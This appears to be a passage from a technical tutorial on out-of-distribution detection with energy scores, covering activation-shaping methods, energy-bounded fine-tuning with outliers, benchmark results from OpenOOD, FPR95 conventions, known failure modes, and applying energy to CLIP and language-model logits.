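SCALE was the best of these methods on ResNet-50 but the worst on ViT-B/16, where ASH also did barely better than chance (52.38). One reason may be that ASH and SCALE compare sums of activations, which makes sense when a ReLU has removed all negative values, as in a ResNet. Transformer features can be negative, and the ratio r then no longer measures how concentrated the activations are. On both transformers, softmax confidence did better than energy, so these methods were modifying a score that was already a poor choice.

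### Subtracting class offsets and combining scores

Some classes get larger logits than others on familiar images, regardless of what a particular photograph shows. To correct for this, Gursoy and Mansard average each class's logit over at most 5,000 held-out familiar images, then subtract that average from the class's logit before computing the energy.

Suppose the average logits are 3 for cat and 0 for dog and fox. A photograph with logits of 6, 0 and 0 has a raw energy score of 6.00, and one with logits of 0, 5 and 0 has 5.01. Subtracting the averages changes the first photograph's logits to 3, 0 and 0 and the second's to -3, 5 and 0, and the scores become 3.09 and 5.01. The second photograph now scores higher because its dog logit is 5 above average, while the first photograph's cat logit is only 3 above average.

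The correction did not help on its own. Average AUROC over the four classifiers was 81.27 with it and 81.82 without it. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of images per class, so the offsets may have been too small to matter.

The correction is one part of the TriScore detector. A second part measures how easily a small change in the features would alter the predicted class, and a third measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. TriScore uses only familiar images to put the three numbers on a common scale, then gives more weight to whichever is most unusual for the input. On ordinary OOD images its average AUROC was 82.67, and seven of the 15 methods in the comparison did better.

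TriScore's advantage was on images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier, where it had the highest average AUROC on all four networks, between 62.11 and 72.04. These figures are still low, and the attacks did not target the detector. Gursoy and Mansard report that TriScore does not withstand attacks that do. It also needs three forward and three backward passes per image, while the energy score needs one forward pass.

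A combination can also need much less computation. *Energy-Aware NECO* (Zhang, Huang and Cao, 2026) flags unfamiliar pixels in driving scenes by combining the energy score with a measure of how much of a pixel's feature vector lies along the main directions of the familiar features. With weights of 0.4 for energy and 0.6 for the feature measure, AUROC was 0.854, compared with 0.817 for energy alone and 0.828 for the feature measure alone.

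### Fine-tuning with an energy-bounded loss

Cross-entropy leaves the overall level of the logits free, and retraining can use that freedom. Liu and colleagues add a term to the loss that sets target energies for familiar images and for a set of outliers, which are images chosen to represent everything the classifier does not know:

L = cross-entropy + λ × [max(0, E(x_in) - m_in)² + max(0, m_out - E(x_out))²]

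The loss penalises a familiar image if its energy is above m_in and an outlier if its energy is below m_out. Both margins are negative, and m_in has to be lower than m_out. With m_in = -23 and m_out = -5, a cat photograph with an energy of -20 has a penalty of 3² = 9, and an outlier with an energy of -9 has a penalty of 4² = 16. Weighted by λ = 0.1, the two penalties add 2.5 to the loss. A cat photograph at -24 and an outlier at -4 add nothing, so training stops pushing their energies apart.

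Liu and colleagues' paper swaps the ranges for the two margins in its description of the experiments, giving m_in as between -3 and -7 and m_out as between -15 and -27. With m_in = -5 and m_out = -23, an in-distribution image and an outlier that both have an energy of -10 would incur no penalty, so the loss would not separate them. The appendix gives the best values as m_in = -23 for CIFAR-10 and -27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out = -5 for both, which fits the formula.

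The same check applies to software. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*, the signs for classifiers match the formula, but both margins default to -1, which leaves no gap between the targets. For segmentation models, the code subtracts the outlier logits from m_out and then computes the energy, instead of subtracting the energy from m_out. The resulting penalty depends mostly on the smallest logits, whereas the energy depends mostly on the largest.

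Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their trained classifiers for ten epochs, which took about six minutes on one graphics card. Each step used 128 familiar images and 256 outliers. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, after images that also appear in CIFAR were removed. They compared the result with outlier exposure, an earlier method that trains the classifier to give every class the same probability for an outlier. The FPR95 figures are averages over the same six test collections as before.

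| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no fine-tuning | 33.01 | 5.16 | 73.60 | 24.04 |
| Outlier exposure | 8.53 | 5.32 | 58.10 | 24.30 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.32 | 4.87 | 47.55 | 24.58 |

These gains are much larger than the gain from replacing softmax confidence with energy, and the classifiers remained about as accurate. But the CIFAR-100 results varied widely between collections. More than half of the average improvement over outlier exposure came from the SVHN house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 65.91% to 28.97%. On iSUN and resized LSUN, two sets of scene photographs, the energy fine-tuned network still accepted 67.23% and 64.83% of the images, while the Mahalanobis detector accepted 26.10% and 21.23% without retraining. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned each network only once, with a fixed random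 seed.

### What the loss teaches the network

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out the energy that minimises this loss. For an input x, let p(in|x) be the probability that x came from the training images and not from the outliers, and write p for short. The average penalty at x is then:

p × (E - m_in)² + (1 - p) × (m_out - E)²

This holds for energies between the two margins, where the minimum lies. Setting the derivative to zero gives E = p × m_in + (1 - p) × m_out, which rearranges to their theorem:

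-E(x) = p(in|x) × (m_out - m_in) - m_out

With m_in = -25 and m_out = -7, the score is 18p + 7, which always lies between 7 and 25. It is 8.8 at p = 0.1, 16 at p = 0.5, where the input is equally likely to come from either set, and 23.2 at p = 0.9. Cross-entropy does not affect this solution, because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the cross-entropy loss.

The ideal fine-tuned score therefore ranks inputs exactly as a classifier that separates training images from outliers would. If the two sets carry equal weight:

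p(in|x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

p_in and p_out are the densities of the training images and of the outliers. The score is an increasing function of p_in/p_out, like the scores of likelihood-ratio detectors, which compare a density with a background model. It changes with the outlier set even if the training images stay the same, so it is not a density of the training images. Suppose the training density at some input is 4, in arbitrary units. If the outlier density there is 1, p is 0.8 and the score is 21.4. If a different outlier set has density 12 there, p is 0.25 and the score is 11.5.

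Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove that the training density alone gives the same ranking as a perfect classifier that separates training images from uniform noise. Telling photographs of animals from noise is easy and teaches a network little about other photographs, which may help explain why density models fail on house numbers.

The theorem describes the best possible solution. A real network only approaches it, and mostly for images like those in the two training sets. An input unlike those in either set has almost no density under either, so training does little to constrain its score.

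### The choice of outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested how much the choice of outlier set matters. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from OpenImages, a collection of varied photographs, and compared it with Liu and colleagues' network, which used outliers from Tiny Images. The table gives FPR95 averaged over seven test collections, six of which are the same in both cases.

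| Outliers | Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | Energy fine-tuning | 10.39 | 65.60 | 18.59 |
| OpenImages | Outlier exposure | 9.58 | 54.05 | 15.20 |
| Tiny Images | Energy fine-tuning | 1.58 | 30.03 | 9.01 |
| Tiny Images | Outlier exposure | 1.96 | 26.12 | 8.27 |

With OpenImages, energy fine-tuning did worse on CIFAR-100 than the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier, which accepted 60.43% of the images. With the Tiny Images, it accepted fewer than half as many. Both CIFAR sets come from the Tiny Images, so those outliers closely resemble the CIFAR-100 test images. The two networks were also trained with different image augmentation, which may explain part of the gap. The Tiny Images are no longer an option for new projects because their creators withdrew them over offensive content.

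The advantage Liu and colleagues reported for energy fine-tuning over outlier exposure also shrank or disappeared. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure had the lower average with both outlier sets. On CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning was slightly better with Tiny Images (32.95% against 34.89%) and slightly worse with OpenImages. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the methods differ little when they use the same data.

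Training with a narrow outlier set can be worse than training with none. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 and also to separate it from SVHN, a task that energy fine-tuning performs implicitly. The network separated SVHN perfectly, but its average FPR95 on other collections was 72.95%, compared with 64.62% for an ordinary classifier. They also found that when the two sets were resized with different algorithms, the network learned to recognise the resizing. It reached perfect accuracy on the training sets but did not detect new outliers.

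They recommend multiplying p(in|x) by the highest class probability as a safeguard, so that an input has to look like both the training images and a particular class. With SVHN as the outliers, this lowered the average from 72.95% to 46.27%. The class probability depends less on the outliers, so it is still somewhat informative when they are badly chosen.

Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning do differ on in-distribution inputs that could belong to any class. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies the issuing country of one-euro coins, with poker chips as outliers. The common side of the coin looks the same in every country, so its correct class probabilities are uniform. Outlier exposure also trains the network to give poker chips uniform probabilities, so the softmax score cannot separate the two. Energy can separate them because it can be low for the coin and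 high for the chip even when both have uniform probabilities.

### Making outliers instead of collecting them

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), published in 2022, avoids collecting outliers by generating them in feature space. During training, it repeats three steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of each class, with the same covariance for all the classes.
2. Draw many samples from each Gaussian and keep those with the lowest density, which lie at the edge of the class.
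3. Pass these samples through the last layer and train the network to tell them from real images by their energies.

The synthetic outliers lie just outside the known classes, where a near-OOD image such as a badger might also fall. By the reasoning of Bitterwolf and colleagues' theorem, the score now depends on the Gaussian assumption instead of a collection of photographs. If the real features of cats form a curved cluster, some synthetic outliers will fall where real cats do. A synthetic feature vector is also not computed from a photograph, so it directly trains only the last layer, and earlier layers do not learn to recognise anything new from it.

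The last layer also limits what any energy score can separate. A classifier with 512 features and 10 classes maps 512 numbers to 10, so at least 502 directions in feature space, called the layer's null space, have no effect on any logit. If the features of a badger photograph and a cat photograph differ only along these directions, the two photographs have the same energy. *FEVER-OOD* (Medina, 2025) reduces the number of features to shrink the null space and adds a training term that increases the last layer's smallest singular value, which is the least the layer stretches any direction perpendicular to the null space. On CIFAR-10, this lowered FPR95 from 33.66% for the baseline model to 28.22%.

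Xu and Yang change the training without using outliers. During both training and testing, their method limits each weight's contribution to a logit, w_ik h_i, so the classifier has to spread its evidence over more units. The limit follows a running average of a high percentile of the contributions, and the engineer chooses the percentile. On CIFAR-10, the energy score's AUROC rose from 87.58 to 91.57 for near-OOD images and from 91.21 to 94.55 for far-OOD images. By contrast, ReAct's clipping after training did not help on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD's results. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Xu and Yang's method reduced far-OOD FPR95 from 34.86% to 30.43%, but near-OOD FPR95 hardly changed, from 60.24% to 59.77%.

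### Outliers that resemble the common classes

The energy-bounded loss gives every outlier the same weight, but a classifier does not spread outliers evenly over its classes. If the training set has a thousand dogs for every fox, the classifier will tend to label most outliers as dogs. Balanced energy regularisation estimates the share of outliers that the classifier assigns to each class and uses these shares to weight each outlier's penalty. The weight is the sum, over the classes, of the outlier's class probability times the class's share raised to a tunable power.

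Suppose the classifier assigns 30% of outliers to cat, 60% to dog and 10% to fox. An outlier with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for those classes gets a weight of 0.03 + 0.48 + 0.01 = 0.52. One with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.17. The loss therefore pushes up the energy of the dog-like outlier about three times as hard as that of the fox-like one. This protects rare classes, because real foxes are few and a strong push on fox-like outliers could raise real foxes' energies too. When it was published, the method achieved state-of-the-art results in image classification with many rare classes and in detecting unfamiliar objects in segmented scenes, two settings where such imbalance is common.

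### Choosing between the two routes

Retraining with outliers is worth the effort when the engineer has outliers that resemble those the system will meet. A hospital that trains a classifier for common skin diseases, for example, may also have labelled photographs of rarer ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a dermatology system that Roy and colleagues trained on such images. Giving each outlier disease its own class improved the detection of diseases absent from training. The engineer should keep some kinds of outlier out of training and test on those, because a low error on the training outliers may only mean that the network has memorised what distinguishes them.

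Retraining also changes the classifier, so it needs to be checked again. Accuracy barely changed in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but when Bitterwolf and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 classifier with OpenImages, it fell from 77.16% to 73.47%. Such a drop might rule out the method for a system that has already passed a safety review. Training a separate output to distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, alongside the classifier from the start, avoided the drop and gave an accuracy of 77.35%.

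If the classifier has to stay fixed, or the unfamiliar inputs can't be predicted, changing the activations is the safer choice because the predictions remain the same. On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, ReAct or SCALE is sensible to try first. On a transformer, it makes sense to check first whether softmax confidence already does better than energy. The methods need to be compared on the classifier that will be deployed, since their ranking can change. SCALE had the lowest FPR95 of the single earlier methods on one group's ResNet-50, but in another benchmark it accepted 80% of near-OOD images on CIFAR-10, compared with 48% for softmax confidence.

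Neither changing activations nor training with outliers is reliable when the unfamiliar classes closely resemble the known ones and the outliers do not cover them. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, energy fine-tuning accepted 84.27% of CIFAR-10 images as familiar when Tiny Images supplied the outliers, and 92.76% when OpenImages did. Softmax confidence without any outliers accepted 81.97% and 80.55% in the corresponding comparisons.

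## Testing a detector and diagnosing how it fails

Detectors change rank from one classifier to the next, so published results can't replace a test on the classifier that an engineer intends to deploy. A sensible order of tests runs from the easiest inputs to the most realistic ones:

1. Far-OOD inputs, such as house numbers for a classifier of cats, dogs and foxes.
2. Near-OOD inputs, such as badgers.
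3. Covariate-shifted inputs of known classes, such as dogs in fog.
4. The mix of inputs that the engineer expects after deployment.

The far-OOD test mainly catches implementation mistakes. If a detector can't separate house numbers from animals, its score may have the wrong sign, or the engineer may have prepared the test images differently from the training images. The near-OOD test is closer to how detectors are actually used, and most detectors do much worse on it.

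In the third test every input has a correct label, so the detector should flag the photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the classifier labels 800 of 1,000 foggy photographs correctly, and the detector flags 150 of those 800 and 120 of the other 200. It has stopped 120 wrong answers and discarded 150 right ones, but the overall flag rate of 27% doesn't distinguish between them.

These tests don't measure how many alarms will be correct, which depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. The fourth test is meant to measure that.

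### Two meanings of FPR95

Liu and colleagues use FPR95 for the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD inputs as the positive class instead, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when it flags 95% of OOD ones. A lower FPR95 is better under both conventions, and the choice between them doesn't affect AUROC.

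The two numbers can differ greatly. The detector in the earlier example scores a tenth of the familiar photographs below every badger and the rest above, so its first FPR95 is 100%. Its second is only 10%, because catching 95% of the badgers means wrongly flagging just that tenth of the familiar photographs.

Software libraries also differ in which inputs they mark as positive. The pytorch-ood library marks OOD inputs (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*), while the detectors library marks familiar ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) takes its comparison figures partly from the original papers and partly from OpenOOD's leaderboard, which is valid only if all the figures use the same convention.

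The OpenOOD figures that Xu and Yang quoted for CIFAR-10 are false-alarm rates. The ASH detector had to flag 79% of the familiar images to catch 95% of the far-OOD ones, which is a different failure from accepting 79% of the unfamiliar images. ASH does badly on CIFAR-10 under either convention, since OpenOOD reports a far-OOD AUROC of 78.49 for it, compared with 91.21 for plain energy.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

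OpenOOD supplies shared datasets, code and results so researchers can compare detectors under the same conditions. Version 1.5 supports 40 methods and four sets of familiar images, including ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

| Familiar images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
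| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Genç and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, describe near-OOD images as semantically or visually closer to the known classes. OpenOOD follows that idea for CIFAR. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for it, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet test sets by how hard they were for detectors in practice. Near-OOD results on ImageNet are therefore lower partly because the near-OOD group was defined as the harder one.

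The benchmark also corrects some errors in earlier tests. It excludes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlap with CIFAR's classes, because a detector is right to accept a truck even if the image comes from a dataset meant to be unfamiliar. It also omits the resized version of LSUN, one of the six datasets in Liu and colleagues' 2020 test, because resizing artefacts make its images trivial to detect. Detectors with adjustable settings are tuned on a separate set of OOD images whose classes don't appear in the final test.

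The table gives AUROC for softmax confidence and energy. The ImageNet-1K network is a ResNet-50, and the others are ResNet-18s.

| Familiar images | Softmax, near | Energy, near | Softmax, far | Energy, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 87.58 | 90.73 | 91.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 80.91 | 77.76 | 79.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 82.50 | 90.13 | 90.86 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 75.89 | 85.23 | 89.47 |

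Energy does better than softmax on all four far-OOD tests and worse on three of the four near-OOD tests. Some of the gaps are too small to be reliable. On CIFAR-10, energy's far-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.92 over three training runs, about twice its lead over softmax. Its lead of more than four points on ImageNet-1K is more convincing, although it comes from a single pretrained network.

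No method in the benchmark is best in every setting. Detectors that clip or prune activations do well on ImageNet and poorly on CIFAR, while one that measures distance to the nearest training images does the reverse. More recent OpenOOD results are similar. In October 2026, Gursoy and Mansard tested detectors on images altered to fool the classifier. Several strong detectors did little better than random guessing on at least one of the four ImageNet networks, and which network varied by detector.

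OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" version, which adds covariate-shifted images of known classes to the familiar set. These images come from ImageNet-C (corruptions such as fog), ImageNet-R (other visual styles) and ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected test set). A detector is now penalized for scoring a foggy dog, which belongs to a known class, as less familiar than a badger, which doesn't. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 against clean familiar images and 0.60 against shifted ones, and half the familiar images are shifted, its full-spectrum AUROC is 0.75. Every method that Zhang and colleagues tested had serious difficulty with this version. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still uses it, with energy as one of the nine baselines.

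### From error rates to alarms

Burapacheep and Li give separate FPR95 figures for each ImageNet test set, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier.

| Test set | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (far) | 43.34 | 31.34 |
| Textures (far) | 60.88 | 45.76 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 50.13 | 38.08 |
| Far-OOD average | 51.45 | 38.39 |
| NINCO (near) | 56.87 | 60.58 |

Energy is 12 to 15 points better on each far-OOD set but almost 4 points worse on NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand. An engineer who tested only on far-OOD images would choose energy, which would be the wrong choice if the unfamiliar inputs resembled NINCO.

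Even at the better FPR95, 38.39%, most alarms can be false. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD. If FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted, as Burapacheep and Li define it, the detector catches about 62 of the 100 OOD inputs. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, or 495, so about one alarm in nine is correct.

However, Burapacheep and Li followed OpenOOD's setup, so their figures may use its convention. If so, the threshold catches 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and flags 38.39% of the familiar ones.

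| What 38.39% measures | True alarms | False alarms | Correct share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs accepted | 62 | 495 | 11% |
| Familiar inputs flagged | 95 | 3,801 | 2.4% |

The general formula is:

correct share of alarms = πc / (πc + (1 - π)f)

where π is the share of inputs that are OOD, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. With c = 0.62 and f = 0.05, raising π from 1% to 10% raises the correct share from 11% to 58%. If π stays at 1%, half the alarms would be correct only if the detector flagged no more than 0.6% of familiar inputs while still catching the same 62.

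Covariate shift makes this worse. Suppose a fifth of the familiar photographs are foggy, and the detector flags 30% of those and 5% of the rest. It then raises 990 false alarms alongside the same 62 true ones, so the fourth test needs realistic shares of both foggy photographs and badgers.

Engineers should also compare detectors at the threshold they will use. In a driving-scene test by Zhang and colleagues, a combination of energy and a feature measure had the highest AUROC, but the entropy of an ensemble's predictions did better when the threshold had to catch nearly every unfamiliar pixel.

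### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that better scores can't fix detectors built on classifiers. Such detectors measure whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, not whether it comes from a different distribution. Training on the known classes alone does not teach a network to detect a change in distribution.

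The simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplane, cat and truck. It reached 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. The features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks also fit dogs, so the dogs' features landed almost entirely among the cats'. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting the dogs, barely better than chance. In a similar test with a smaller network trained only on cars and trucks, dogs got the same confidence scores as trucks.

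They then estimated how much of the failure comes from the features themselves. Using features from ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar images from OOD images. The oracle learns from labeled examples of both, which real detectors don't have. Even so, it could not separate the two cleanly on hard OOD sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, though a classifier with a curved boundary might reduce it.

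The oracle still did better than the actual detectors. Much of the gap came from feature directions that are irrelevant to the particular OOD set. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what kind of OOD data the detector will face.

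Detectors can also flag a familiar image as unfamiliar because the classifier is uncertain about its label. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes classifiers less certain about them. When the familiar set contained only these photographs, logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 against ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet-1K. The opposite error occurs with the "striped" class of Textures. The classifiers labelled these unfamiliar images as confidently as familiar ones, and all the detectors were close to chance on them.

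More data and larger models helped, but slowly. DINOv2 is a family of vision models pretrained without labels on a very large image collection, and its largest model still had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD. Training with outliers improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most unfamiliar classes but lowered its accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.

Not all of this applies to energy equally. Three results do so directly:

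- Energy computes its value from the features, so if a badger and a dog have the same features, they have the same energy.
- The researchers tested energy on 14 models and three OOD sets, and on average it accepted more than 60% of the OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. On ImageNet-OOD it accepted about 80% with a ResNet-50 and about 46% with the largest DINOv2 model.
- They plotted energy's distribution on the striped textures and found no threshold that separated them cleanly from familiar images.

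The published table behind the second result may have its energy and entropy columns swapped, because the column labelled entropy tracks the maximum logit, as energy normally does. The two columns differ by less than five points for these two models.

The argument about label uncertainty applies less well to energy than to softmax confidence, because when two similar dog breeds get equally high logits, softmax confidence falls but the energy score does not. Li, Lu and colleagues tested training with outliers using outlier exposure, not the energy-bounded loss.

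The best reply is that a detector can be useful without catching every OOD input. In the 10,000-input example, the detector that catches 62 of the 100 OOD inputs accepts the other 38 along with 9,405 familiar ones. This lowers the OOD share of accepted inputs from 1% to 0.4%, but it also sends 495 familiar inputs for review. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a review costs and how much harm a wrong answer does. The researchers concede that these methods sometimes get reasonable benchmark results, that pretraining on many classes generally helps, and that adding an "anything else" class can work if its examples represent the inputs that will arrive.

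But the reply justifies only an average benefit. If the 100 OOD inputs were all striped textures, the detector would catch about five of them and still raise 495 false alarms. Which side is right therefore depends on whether the engineer can predict the kinds of unfamiliar input the detector will meet. A company that sorts waste can photograph most of the objects that might turn up, but the maker of a self-driving car cannot.

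### Known failures and how to check for them

**Unseen classes that share decisive features.** The standard case is dogs among cats. The sign is that the detector catches some unfamiliar classes far more often than others, and the model gives most of the missed images the same label. To check for this, the engineer can remove a known class, retrain, and see whether the detector flags that class. If retraining is impractical, a few hundred photographs of a likely unfamiliar class are enough to train a linear oracle. If the oracle separates them from the known classes and energy does not, another score on the same features may work. If the oracle also fails, the system probably needs different features.

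**Ambiguous or rare known classes.** Suppose a cat photograph has logits of 10, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox, and a dog photograph has 2, 10 and 1. If the network pools its features by averaging, a photograph with a cat in one half and a dog in the other will have logits of roughly 6, 6 and 1, the average of the two sets. Its energy score is then 6.7 instead of 10, so a threshold of 7 would flag it although both animals are known classes.

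Rare classes have a similar problem, because the network has had few training steps to raise their logits. The overall flag rate can hide this problem. If 20 of 1,000 held-out photographs show foxes, a detector may flag 5% of all the photographs but 12 of the 20 fox photographs, or 60%. To check for these problems, one can compute the flag rate for each class and look through the flagged photographs for crowded scenes.

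**Shifts that the last layer ignores.** A classifier's last layer responds to only some directions in feature space, and a change along any other direction barely affects the energy. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem is severe when all the training images come from one kind of source, such as a single microscope or satellite. The features that mark an image as a satellite photograph are then common to every class and don't help to tell a forest from a river, so cross-entropy doesn't preserve them and weight decay shrinks them.

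The gradient of the energy with respect to the logits is minus the vector of class probabilities, whose length is at most 1, so the energy can't change by more than the logits do. If moving 1 unit along the directions the last layer ignores changes the logits by at most 0.05, then moving 4 units along them to reach an X-ray image changes the energy by at most 0.2. The energy scores of familiar images usually vary by much more than that.

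Their Proposition 1 extends this to whole distributions of scores, for both energy and softmax confidence. It assumes the unfamiliar images look like familiar ones along the directions the last layer uses. When the images differ along those directions, energy can still detect the unfamiliar ones.

They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on eight such datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images and photographs of food. One test used images from entirely different domains, and the other used classes withheld from the same domain. The table gives the share of familiar images that each detector flagged when it caught 95% of the OOD images; for a random score, that share would be 95%.

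| Detector | Different domain | Unseen class, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 52.69 | 73.92 |
| Softmax confidence | 51.31 | 73.01 |
| Mahalanobis | 25.55 | 70.12 |
| Mahalanobis on frozen DINOv2 features | 1.09 | 81.21 |

The energy score flagged more than half of the familiar images as unfamiliar, even when the unfamiliar ones were as different as house numbers shown to a tissue classifier. Detection on that test was nearly perfect with DINOv2's features, but they were the worst at separating unseen classes within a domain, since DINOv2 never learned those classes. Across domains, the Mahalanobis detector made half as many errors as the energy score, so the features retain some of the signal, even though the theory also predicts that distance scores will fail.

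When Yang and colleagues trained the classifiers to predict part of DINOv2's features as well as the labels, the energy detector improved to 41.73% across domains and 67.48% within them. The Mahalanobis detector improved more, to 13.94% and 59.07%.

The check for this failure is the effective rank of the features, a measure of how many directions they really use:

effective rank = exp(-Σ_i s_i log s_i)

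Here s_i is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. If three directions hold 50%, 25% and 25% of the variance, the effective rank is 2.8. In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was about equal to the number of classes, although the network has 2,048 features. An engineer who finds such a value should expect energy to miss changes of sensor or style, and can add a second score that measures how far an input's features extend outside the main directions. In most of the tests, that distance was larger on average for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

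FEVER-OOD addresses one weakness with two changes, a smaller feature layer and a penalty on directions that the last layer barely uses. Combining them on a classifier trained with synthetic outliers lowered average FPR95 from 72.44% to 63.51%, while the smaller layer alone left it almost unchanged at 72.56%. With both changes, FPR95 fell from 81.03% to 59.22% on house numbers but rose slightly on Textures.

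**A change of architecture or training.** Two networks with the same accuracy can have quite different energies. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) used 56 ImageNet checkpoints in OpenOOD to study how the training recipe alone affects detection. In OpenOOD's own results, training with the image augmentation AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.17 to 82.16, while PixMix, another augmentation, lowered its far-OOD AUROC from 95.74 to 92.17. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on one domain, its effective rank fell during training and its FPR95 tended to rise.

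The usual sign of an outdated threshold is that the flag rate on familiar inputs moves away from 5% after a model update. The engineer should set the threshold again and repeat all four tests whenever the model changes.

Pretraining can also make a detector look better than it is. Li, Lu and colleagues compared 54 models and found that detection performance on ImageNet-OOD jumped suddenly for some models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. OpenOOD's SSB-hard set has the same problem because it comes from the same collection. Comparing the test sets with the list of pretraining data can reveal this overlap.

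If the training outliers come from another dataset, the network may learn how the two datasets look instead of which classes they contain. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that such a detector does badly on unfamiliar inputs from a new domain. A detector with this problem scores almost perfectly on held-out images from the outlier collection and poorly on other unfamiliar images. A good check uses unfamiliar classes photographed in the same way as the known ones. Peng and colleagues' method draws its outliers from a mixed, unlabelled collection. It treats high-scoring images as known classes and low-scoring ones as outliers, and discards those in between.

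**Inputs altered to lower their energy.** A detector that passes all four tests may still fail against an attacker who searches for changes that lower an input's energy and so make it look typical.

### Models that score captions or next tokens

The log-sum-exp formula also applies unchanged to the logits of vision-language and language models. The result means something different for each type of model, and it is not a density of inputs for either.

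CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, classifies a photograph by comparing it with a list of captions such as "a photo of a cat", and each logit is the similarity between the photograph and one caption. Suppose a cat photograph gets logits of 28, 22 and 20 for the cat, dog and fox captions, and a badger photograph gets 24, 23 and 22. Their energy scores are 28.0 and 24.4, so a threshold of 26 flags the badger. If an engineer adds the caption "a photo of a badger" and its logit is 31, the badger photograph's score rises to 31.0. Adding a caption doesn't change how common the photograph is, so the score can't be its density.

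CLIP's training fixes the level of the logits, which cross-entropy leaves free, because it also compares each caption with many images. In the ideal case, the logit for image x and caption t is log[p(x|t) / p(x)] plus a constant, where p(x) is the density of all the training images. The energy score therefore measures how much more common the image is among images with the listed captions than among images in general. Two images get the same logit for a caption if the caption raises their densities by the same factor, even if one image is a hundred times as common as the other.

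This makes the score closer to a likelihood ratio than to a density. That might be an advantage, but it has not made detection reliable. In tests by Li, Lu and colleagues, the energy detector accepted about three quarters of the ImageNet-OOD images with a smaller CLIP-pretrained model and about two thirds with a larger one.

They also tested BART, a language model, after fine-tuning it to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. At thresholds that accept 95% of familiar inputs, energy accepted 95.0% of sentence pairs from SNLI and 88.3% from QNLI, while softmax confidence accepted 95.6% and 82.6%.

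The SNLI figure is no better than chance, but it is weak evidence of failure. SNLI uses the same three labels with sentences based on image captions, so it tests covariate shift, and accepting its pairs may be right if the classifier still labels them correctly. QNLI pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia and is a better test of unfamiliar inputs. Energy did worse than softmax on QNLI, and both missed more than four fifths of the pairs.

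At each position in a text, a language model produces one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. If the tokens of a three-token text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model gives the text a probability of 0.01, the product of the three. Adding 6 to every logit raises the energy score at each position by 6 but leaves the text's probability at 0.01.

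A language model already assigns an exact probability to each text, and the free energy of its next-token logits does not affect that probability. An engineer who wants a density should use this probability, but simple inputs can have high densities under text models, as they do under image models.

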